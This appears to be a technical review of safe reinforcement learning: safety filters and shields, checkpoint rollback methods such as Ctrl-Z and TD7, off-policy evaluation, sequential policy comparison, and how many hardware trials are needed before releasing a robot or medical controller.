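*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training an agent behind a safety filter need not lower the best performance achievable under the safety rule, provided that the same filter remains active in service. The robots in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also keep their training filter, although they learned strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. If a sensor fault disables the filter, the policy may have no safe behaviour of its own.

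An engineer can measure this dependence by switching the filter off in a simulator. Cinun and Hu tested navigation policies this way on the training maps. Their own policy reached the goal in 99.7% of episodes with the filter and 95.1% without it. A policy trained with a simpler filter, which didn't check whether the robot could still stop, dropped from 90.1% to 76.6%. During training on hardware, the log should contain both the proposed and the applied action. If the return rises while the filter intervenes as often as before, the agent is probably relying on it.

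The actor's gradient should account for the filter. In the wall example, the filter applies the smaller of the proposed speed and 1.0. Above 1.0, changing the proposal has no effect, so the correct gradient is zero. A common shortcut computes the gradient as if the filter passed every action unchanged. If the critic rates higher speeds better, the shortcut keeps pushing the proposal up, although the robot can't go any faster. When an action has several components, the correct gradient removes only the blocked direction, so the policy can still learn to steer sideways.

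When Cinun and Hu used the shortcut in training, success on their hardest unseen map fell from 61.4% to 6.2%. The filter calculated its corrections the same way in both cases, so the difference came from what the policy had learned.

Penalizing the agent for needing correction is another way to discourage reliance on the filter, but it did not always help. Removing the penalty lowered the success rate on the easiest unseen map from 98.8% to 95.6% but raised it on the hardest from 61.4% to 76.2%. A policy that avoids every correction may give up routes that the filter would have made safe.

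They then froze the policy and ran it on a real four-legged robot, 30 times on each of two maps. It succeeded in 73.3% and 76.7% of the trials, while the best competing methods reached 63.3% and 16.7%. These gains are useful but fall well short of guaranteed safety. Even in simulation, 38.6% of the episodes on the hardest map ended in a collision or fall with the filter on. The safety theorem assumes continuous control of a simplified robot, but this robot chose an action ten times a second and saw obstacles only within five metres.

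### Constraints that failed on new patients

A policy can meet its constraint throughout training and still be unsafe once the plant changes. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested this with simulated diabetes patients. Eight constrained algorithms learned to recommend insulin doses and meals. Each policy trained on a single patient in one-day episodes, then treated nine new patients for seven days each. The patients differed in how strongly they responded to insulin and how fast they absorbed it, and the policy could not observe these differences directly.

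The main measure was *time in range*, the share of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. CPO achieved 87.3% on its training patients and 76.7% on new ones. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier fell from 85.3% to 75.2%. A drop of ten percentage points means about 2.4 fewer hours in range each day. Seven of the eight algorithms deteriorated like this, and the eighth had already performed badly on its training patients. The cost limit constrained only the average outcome for the patient used in training, so it did not guarantee safe outcomes for other patients.

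Kwon and colleagues then added a shield without retraining the policy. A model adapts to the patient's recent history and predicts glucose up to two hours ahead for the most likely doses. The shield makes a dose less likely if predicted glucose drops below 80, a margin of 10 above the clinical limit. When current glucose is below 60, the shield blocks insulin and recommends fast-acting carbohydrate. When it is between 60 and 80, the predictive check is off because small prediction errors in that range had triggered repeated, unnecessary corrections.

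The benefit depended on the type of diabetes and the treatment. These are the changes in time in range, in percentage points:

| Patients | CPO | PPO with multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2, insulin pump | +13.5 | +14.2 |
| Type 1, insulin pump | +4.7 | +8.1 |
| Type 2, no pump | +5.2 | +4.5 |

In the last group, the shield also made glucose more variable under PPO, so a better time in range did not mean steadier control.

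A simpler shield with fixed rules often did worse than no shield. It corrected high glucose with large doses, which caused low glucose, and then recommended food, so the patient's glucose swung back and forth. The predictive shield avoided most of these swings, but it can only choose among actions that the policy already considers likely. When the policy was very poor, the fixed rules sometimes worked better.

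The shield's theorem covers only doses that pass the check. Such a dose is unlikely to cause low glucose if the model rarely overestimates glucose by more than the margin. But the shield only makes rejected doses less likely, so the policy can still recommend one. Unannounced meals or acute stress can also make the predictions wrong, and all the patients were simulated.

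## Testing each new policy and rolling back when it is worse

A shield or filter checks individual actions, but an engineer can also test the policy as a whole by running it for several episodes and comparing its performance with that of earlier versions. If the new policy is worse, the engineer can return to an earlier one, which is called a *rollback*. To make this possible, the training program saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the learner's parameters, at regular intervals.

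The difficult part is comparing the new policy with the old one. Returns vary from episode to episode, so the engineer has to decide how large a drop means the new policy is worse. Some dangerous changes also barely affect returns in a short test.

### The Ctrl-Z procedure

Dasagi and colleagues added a test phase to ordinary off-policy training. Their algorithm, Ctrl-Z, repeats four steps:

1. Train for 30 episodes.
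2. Freeze the networks, run the current policy for 20 test episodes, and save the parameters together with the 20 returns.
3. Compare these returns with the 20 that each earlier checkpoint earned in its own test. Each comparison has 400 pairs of one current and one earlier return. Calculate the share of pairs that the current policy wins.
4. If the lowest share is below 0.1, go back to the checkpoint that produced it. Otherwise continue from the current parameters.

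The share of pairs won is the statistic of the Mann–Whitney test, a standard way to compare two samples. It estimates the probability that a random episode under the current policy earns more than a random episode under the earlier one:

P(R_curr > R_prev) = ∫ p_curr(x) × CDF_prev(x) dx

Here p_curr is the density of the current returns, and CDF_prev(x) is the probability that the earlier policy earns less than x. The published paper mistakenly has 1 − CDF_prev(x) in the integral, which gives the probability that the earlier policy earns more. Its formula for the share of pairs is correct, so the misprint affects only someone who implements the integral.

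Counting pairs uses only the order of the returns, so one episode with an extreme return can't dominate the result. Dasagi and colleagues also considered fitting a bell curve to each set of returns, but the simulated hopper's returns often didn't fit a bell curve, and their distribution changed shape during training.

The printed formula counts a tie as a loss, which matters when the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If two policies each succeed in 90% of episodes, the current one wins only 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of the pairs, so the rule rolls back to the earlier policy even though it performs no better. Counting each tie as half a win raises the share to 50%.

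### Results in simulation

The main experiments covered six simulated tasks, five in which a robot had to move forward quickly and one in which an arm had to reach a target. Dasagi and colleagues added Ctrl-Z to DDPG and to TD3, and chose every training setting at random from between 50% and 150% of its recommended value. Each run lasted a million steps, including those used for testing. They scored a run by its average reward over all of training, so a collapse lowered the score even if the policy recovered before the end.

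Ctrl-Z improved on plain DDPG in five of the six tasks but made no significant difference to TD3. When DDPG's learning rate was doubled, it recovered from performance collapses much faster with Ctrl-Z than without it. Counting pairs generally worked slightly better than comparing average returns.

The threshold of 0.1 came from a separate pole-balancing task, where a deliberately noisy version of REINFORCE was trained 50 times at each threshold. Any value between 0.05 and 0.2 worked well.

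Dasagi and colleagues' results are good evidence that rollback can rescue a badly tuned learner in a simulator, but they give an engineer who already uses TD3 little reason to expect a higher return. Dasagi and colleagues ran no tests on hardware, and they chose an optimiser without momentum to isolate the effect of rollback. With Adam, if a program restored the weights but not the optimiser's running averages, its first updates would move the weights partly in the direction that had caused the collapse.

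The Ctrl-Z paper also argues against trust regions. TRPO and PPO restrain every large change, including those that would have greatly improved the policy, whereas Ctrl-Z lets the learner take steps of any size and reverses the bad ones. The argument is convincing for a simulator, where a bad policy wastes only computing time. On a robot, a trust region may prevent a fall, whereas a rollback happens only after one. If performance collapses just after a test, the robot may behave badly for 30 training episodes and 20 test episodes before the program reverts. The experiments didn't include TRPO or PPO, so they don't show how much improvement a trust region would have prevented. An engineer can also combine a trust region with rollback.

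### What the rule detects

If the returns of both policies follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, the difference between two random returns, one from each policy, has a standard deviation 1.41 times as large. The current policy then has the higher return in 10% of pairs when its average is 1.28 × 1.41 = 1.8 standard deviations lower. For a robot that averages 1,000, that means a fall to about 640 if the standard deviation is 200, or to about 910 if it is 50.

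When nothing has changed, the share varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.09. A share below 0.1 is more than four standard deviations from 0.5, so a single comparison raises a false alarm less than once in 100,000 times. A test that makes 100 comparisons with equally good checkpoints would raise a false alarm less than once in 1,000 times.

| Change since the checkpoint | Expected share of pairs won | Does the rule revert? |
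|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | Almost never |
| Average falls by 1 standard deviation | 0.24 | Rarely |
| Average falls by 1.8 standard deviations | 0.10 | About half the time |
| Average falls by 3 standard deviations | 0.02 | Almost always |
| 5% of episodes now end in a crash | 0.475 | Almost never |
| 80% of episodes now end in a crash | 0.10 | About half the time |

Comparing each new policy with every checkpoint, not just the latest, lets the rule catch a slow decline. If the average drops by 0.3 standard deviations between tests, consecutive results differ little, but after six or seven such drops the policy is far enough below its best version for the rule to detect the decline.

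The last two rows assume that the old policy never crashed and that episodes without a crash are as good as before. A crash loses all its pairs, but the amount of damage it does has no further effect on the result. This makes the method robust to freak returns, which is a weakness when the rare episodes are the ones that matter. If the new policy crashes in 5% of episodes, there is also a 36% probability (0.95^20) that none of the 20 tests contains a crash. An engineer who uses Ctrl-Z on a machine should count crashes separately.

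The tests take up 20 of every 50 episodes, or 40%. The program stores the test data in the replay buffer and makes extra updates to keep up with them, but the policy doesn't improve during a test. With episodes of 1,000 steps at 20 steps a second, one cycle takes about 42 minutes, of which 17 are testing. The A1 robot learned to walk in about 20 minutes, so Ctrl-Z with these settings would not have finished its first cycle by then.

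### Saving the best policy while training continues

A program can also keep a copy of the best policy for use without interfering with the learner. In *For SALE*, Fujimoto and colleagues measured how often TD3's performance drops late in a run of 5 million steps. After any given test, there was about a 30% chance that at least one of the next ten would be at least 50% worse. Published learning curves often hide such drops because they average over several training runs and neighbouring tests.

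TD7, an extension of TD3, holds each policy fixed for up to 20 episodes and then makes all the updates it has postponed. It scores a policy by its worst episode. As soon as one return is below the saved policy's worst return, the test ends and training resumes. If all 20 returns are above the saved policy's worst, the current policy replaces the saved one.

If a policy crashes in 5% of episodes, this test has a 64% chance of finding a crash, while Ctrl-Z's threshold would almost never trigger. Stopping early also spares the robot further falls, whereas Ctrl-Z runs all 20 test episodes even if the robot falls every time.

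A saved policy protects whoever uses it, but training continues from the current policy. If the current policy has collapsed, it keeps collecting poor data.

In simulation, checkpoints improved TD7's results on the two-legged walker. After 5 million steps, with ten runs per version, it scored 7,397 with them and 6,519 without them. On the other four robots, the differences were within the margin of error. Scoring a policy by the average of its episodes worked about as well as scoring it by the worst one, so these results don't show that using the worst episode produces better policies.

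Long tests clearly hurt performance early in training, when the policy should change quickly. With up to 50 test episodes from the start, the half-cheetah scored 6,658 after 300,000 steps, compared with 15,031 for the standard version. The standard version tests each policy on one episode for the first 750,000 steps and on up to 20 after that. When it makes this switch, it also lowers the saved policy's score by 10%, because a score from one episode may have been lucky.

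Any method that picks the best of many checkpoints tends to favor those that were lucky in testing. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and each gets 20 test episodes. The highest average score will overstate that checkpoint's true performance by about 0.42 standard deviations of the single-episode score, on average. The engineer should therefore test the chosen checkpoint again on new episodes and use only those to predict how it will perform.

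### Judging a policy before it runs

Both methods test the new policy by letting it control the machine. *Off-policy evaluation* instead estimates the new policy's return from episodes recorded while an older policy was in control. This puts nobody at risk, and Dasagi and colleagues suggest it as a way to reduce the amount of testing on the machine.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses estimates from recorded episodes to decide whether to release a new policy. The user chooses a minimum performance and an error rate δ, for example 5%. The algorithm searches for a candidate policy using a fifth of the episodes, then calculates a lower bound on the candidate's performance from the other four fifths. If the bound is at or above the minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The algorithm keeps the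 test episodes out of the search because a search through many policies would otherwise find one that merely looks good on those episodes.

Each recorded episode gives one estimate of the candidate's performance:

estimate = R × the product over all steps of π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

R is the recorded return, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An episode counts for more if the new policy would have been more likely to take the same actions. Unlike TRPO's estimate L, this estimate accounts for the change in the states that a policy visits, because it uses the whole episode.

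Multiplying so many ratios makes the estimate extremely noisy in long episodes. Suppose an update moves the mean target of one joint by 0.005 radians, a tenth of its standard deviation of 0.05. A common rule of thumb is to divide the number of recorded episodes by the average squared weight, which gives the equivalent number of direct tests. By this rule, 100 recorded episodes of 100 steps are equivalent to about 37 direct tests, while 22,000 recorded episodes of 1,000 steps are equivalent to about one. The problem is far worse on the A1, which has 12 joints.

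Thomas and colleagues tested their method on tasks much simpler than walking. On Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, the method with their most rigorous bound approved a better policy after 900 episodes, or after 400 with a more careful search. With a bound based on statistical *bootstrapping*, which resamples the recorded episodes many times, it could approve one after as few as 50. The bootstrap is only approximate, so its error rate can exceed δ, but in these tests at most 0.6% of the decisions were wrong, compared with the 5% that the user had allowed.

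The guarantee limits the chance of a bad release to δ in any one round. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) gave a bound of 2δ on the chance of at least one bad release over many rounds. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ for k rounds. With δ = 5%, the bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds. To keep the total risk over those 20 rounds to at most 5%, the engineer would have to set δ to 0.25% in each round, which takes more data.

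*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a driving controller trained with PPO's objective. The controller adopts a new policy only if a lower bound on that policy's performance, computed from stored data, is at least the current policy's estimated performance. A rule-based driver takes over whenever it would do better than the learned one. The return was 108% higher than a PPO planner's in emergency braking and 64% higher in everyday driving. Since the method adds both an update test and a fallback driver, these figures don't show how much the test contributed. Hu and colleagues describe the improvement as monotonic, but their bound uses the bootstrap, and the risk of an error still adds up over many updates.

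A more cautious approach limits where the new policy may differ from the old one. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) builds on an algorithm that keeps the old policy's probability for any action that has too little data in a given state. The algorithm suits problems with a manageable number of states. A robot with continuous joint angles almost never visits the same state twice, so the engineer would first have to decide which states count as similar.

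For a robot with long episodes, stored data can at best screen out poor candidate policies. Such data are more useful when episodes are short, the policy chooses among a few actions, and the log contains the probability of each choice.

### Comparing two policies with fewer trials

If the new policy has to run, the engineer need not fix the number of trials in advance. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) notes that robot evaluations often stop at 10 to 60 trials. An engineer who runs an ordinary significance test after every trial and stops at the first good result will declare false improvements too often. The paper's method, N-SCORE, allows a check after every trial without raising that error rate.

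It runs the old and new policies in pairs and scores each run between 0 and 1. The evidence X starts at 1, and after each pair the program updates it:

X ← X × (1 + ξ (r_new − r_old))

The number ξ lies between 0 and 1, and the program chooses it using only earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, X doesn't grow on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An engineer who accepts an error rate of 5% can therefore declare the new policy better once X reaches 20. If ξ is fixed at 0.5, X is multiplied by 1.5 each time only the new policy succeeds and halved each time only the old policy does, so eight wins for the new policy without a loss are enough to bring X past 20.

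On records of more than 4,500 robot trials and 2,000 simulated ones, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests that fix the number of trials in advance. Scoring partial progress distinguished policies faster than scoring only success or failure. Partial scores can separate a policy that completes 90% of a task from one that never moves, while both have a success rate of zero. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) describes an earlier test of this kind for trials scored only as success or failure.

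The engineer can run the same test with the roles swapped. Strong evidence that the new policy is better supports a release, and strong evidence that the old one is better supports a rollback. If there is no strong evidence either way within the planned number of trials, the old policy should stay in service while training continues.

### What to change after a collapse

A rollback alone doesn't remove the cause of a collapse. If the learner resumes from the same checkpoint with the same settings and similar data, it may collapse again. Dasagi and colleagues acknowledge that their learner gets no information about what went wrong.

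The method in *Long-MDR* restores the optimiser's state along with the policy, then changes the learning rate and the entropy bonus. The new settings should address the cause of the collapse. If it began because the critic overestimated values, for example, making the policy more random would be the wrong response.

Zhang, Su and Li (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery*, kept the damaged policy and only slowed its learning. Their method section defines the warning signal as the variance of the critic's prediction errors. But in the experiments, the program appears to have monitored the return, and it cut the learning rate by 15% when the return dropped sharply.

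The experiment started from 23 good checkpoints from PPO training and caused a collapse from each by randomly reversing the sign of the advantages. The self-monitoring agent ended with a higher return than plain PPO in 13 cases and a lower one in 10. It recovered better in 12 cases and worse in 11. A fair coin would land heads at least 13 times in 23 tosses about a third of the time, so these results don't support the abstract's statement that the method significantly reduces late failures. After moderate collapses, the agent recovered better than plain PPO in six of eight cases, but that is a small group. The experiment also didn't test the obvious alternative of returning each run to the good checkpoint it had started from.

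Rollback can also be meant to free a policy from a local optimum, a behaviour that small changes no longer improve. Larchenko used restarts for this purpose in the cloth-folding competition, so they did not require a test showing that the latest policy was worse.

These two uses of rollback call for different handling of recent data. Someone who rolls back to escape a local optimum wants to keep all the new data, because training on them will move the old network somewhere else. After a collapse, the recent episodes may be mostly failures. An off-policy critic can still learn from them which actions to avoid, but they shouldn't crowd out the good data. Ctrl-Z has no step that removes them from the buffer, while the procedure of Rahn and colleagues restores the buffer too. Saving a copy of the buffer with each checkpoint makes it possible to keep the new data or discard them.

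### Undoing an update does not undo an action

A rollback restores the policy's earlier parameters but does not undo the physical effects of the policy it replaces. A robot that fell stays where it fell, with any damage from the fall, and a patient still has the insulin that the last policy gave.

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, studied the other kind of rollback, which returns the agent to its previous *state*. Their program estimates how often the agent can get back to a state within a set number of steps, and it penalises actions that are hard to reverse. If an action turns out much worse than expected, the program also puts the agent back where it was. In a small grid world with a cliff, the method cut falls by more than 99.8% and raised the average return by 55%, with most of the benefit coming from the resets.

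Such a reset is easy in a grid world and often possible in a simulator. Larchenko's program saved the position and velocity of the simulated cloth just as a promising attempt went wrong, then restored them so that the policy could try again. On a real table, somebody has to lay the garment out again by hand. A physical machine can undo some actions by moving back, but not a collision, and rolling back the policy does not protect against one.

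### A release procedure

The following procedure is for a controller that trains in rounds, with one tested policy in service and another in training.

1. Save the whole controller. Besides the networks, the optimiser's state and the replay buffer, this includes the amount of action noise, any penalty weights, the version of the safety filter, and the statistics that scale the sensor readings. If the program divided speeds by 0.5 when it saved the policy and divides them by 1.0 now, the restored policy will react as if the robot were moving at half its real speed.
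2. Test the policy as it will run in service. Ctrl-Z's test episodes include exploration noise, which is right for judging training but wrong for a policy that will run without noise.
3. Alternate between the old and new policies on the same machine. Ctrl-Z compares today's returns with returns from earlier tests. If a joint has worn since then, every policy will earn less, and the rule will blame the latest one. Off-policy evaluation has the same weakness, since its guarantees assume that the plant hasn't changed.
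4. Write down the limits before the first trial. They should include the smallest acceptable return, the number of trials, and the events that end the test at once, such as a collision or a motor that overheats.
5. Let the program roll back by itself, but have a person approve each release. Going back to a policy that recently passed its tests is usually the cautious choice, and waiting for approval would prolong the bad behaviour. A release carries the greater risk. The person who approves it should not be the one who trained the policy, and should see every failed trial as well as the averages. For a medical device, the release must also stay within the change plan that the regulator authorised.
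6. Stop training if it keeps failing. Two rollbacks to the same checkpoint are a reasonable limit, after which someone should look for the cause.

Monitoring should continue after the release and cover behaviour as well as reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that when language-model agents collapsed in training, the number of turns they took per task changed about 15 training steps before the reward fell. It recommends saving a checkpoint and intervening as soon as such a signal rises to about 1.5 times its normal level, a figure it calls a rule of thumb. For a walking robot, the equivalent signal might be step frequency or motor current, but the lead time may differ. A checkpoint saved when the alarm goes off may already contain the fault, so the engineer should keep older ones.

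Approval covers only the frozen copy of the policy that passed the tests. Returns measured after updates show that a single further update can ruin a good policy, so the approval no longer applies if the controller keeps learning in service.

### How many trials to require

A comparison of average returns can show that a new policy is better, but it provides little evidence about rare failures. For those, the engineer needs to know how many trials without a failure would be surprising if the policy were unsafe. If the failure rate is p, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. To support a rate below p with 95% confidence, n must be large enough to bring this probability down to 5%:

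| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time at 50 seconds per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 24 minutes |
| 5% | 59 | 49 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 4.2 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 42 hours |

A Ctrl-Z test has 20 trials, and even if all of them succeed, a failure rate of almost 14% can't be ruled out at 95% confidence. Snyder and colleagues describe 10 to 60 trials as common. By the same standard, 10 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 26%, and 60 rule out rates above about 5%.

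A failure during the 299 trials ends the demonstration, and the engineer can't keep restarting it with the same policy until a run has no failures. The engineer can choose beforehand to allow one failure, but then needs 473 trials to reach the same conclusion. To pass reliably, a policy's failure rate must be well below the limit. A policy that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299.

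The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions in service. Three hundred runs from the same starting position on the same floor mostly repeat one test. The trials should vary the load, surface, battery level and anything else that changes in use, because the results provide no evidence about untested conditions.

The acceptable failure rate depends on how often the machine will run and how much harm a failure causes. A robot that performs 200 tasks a day with a failure rate of 1% will fail about twice a day, which may be tolerable for a robot that folds towels but not for one that lifts patients. When failures are severe, showing that the rate is low enough soon takes more trials than anyone can run on hardware, so developers have to justify release with a tested fallback or physical limits on what the machine can do.
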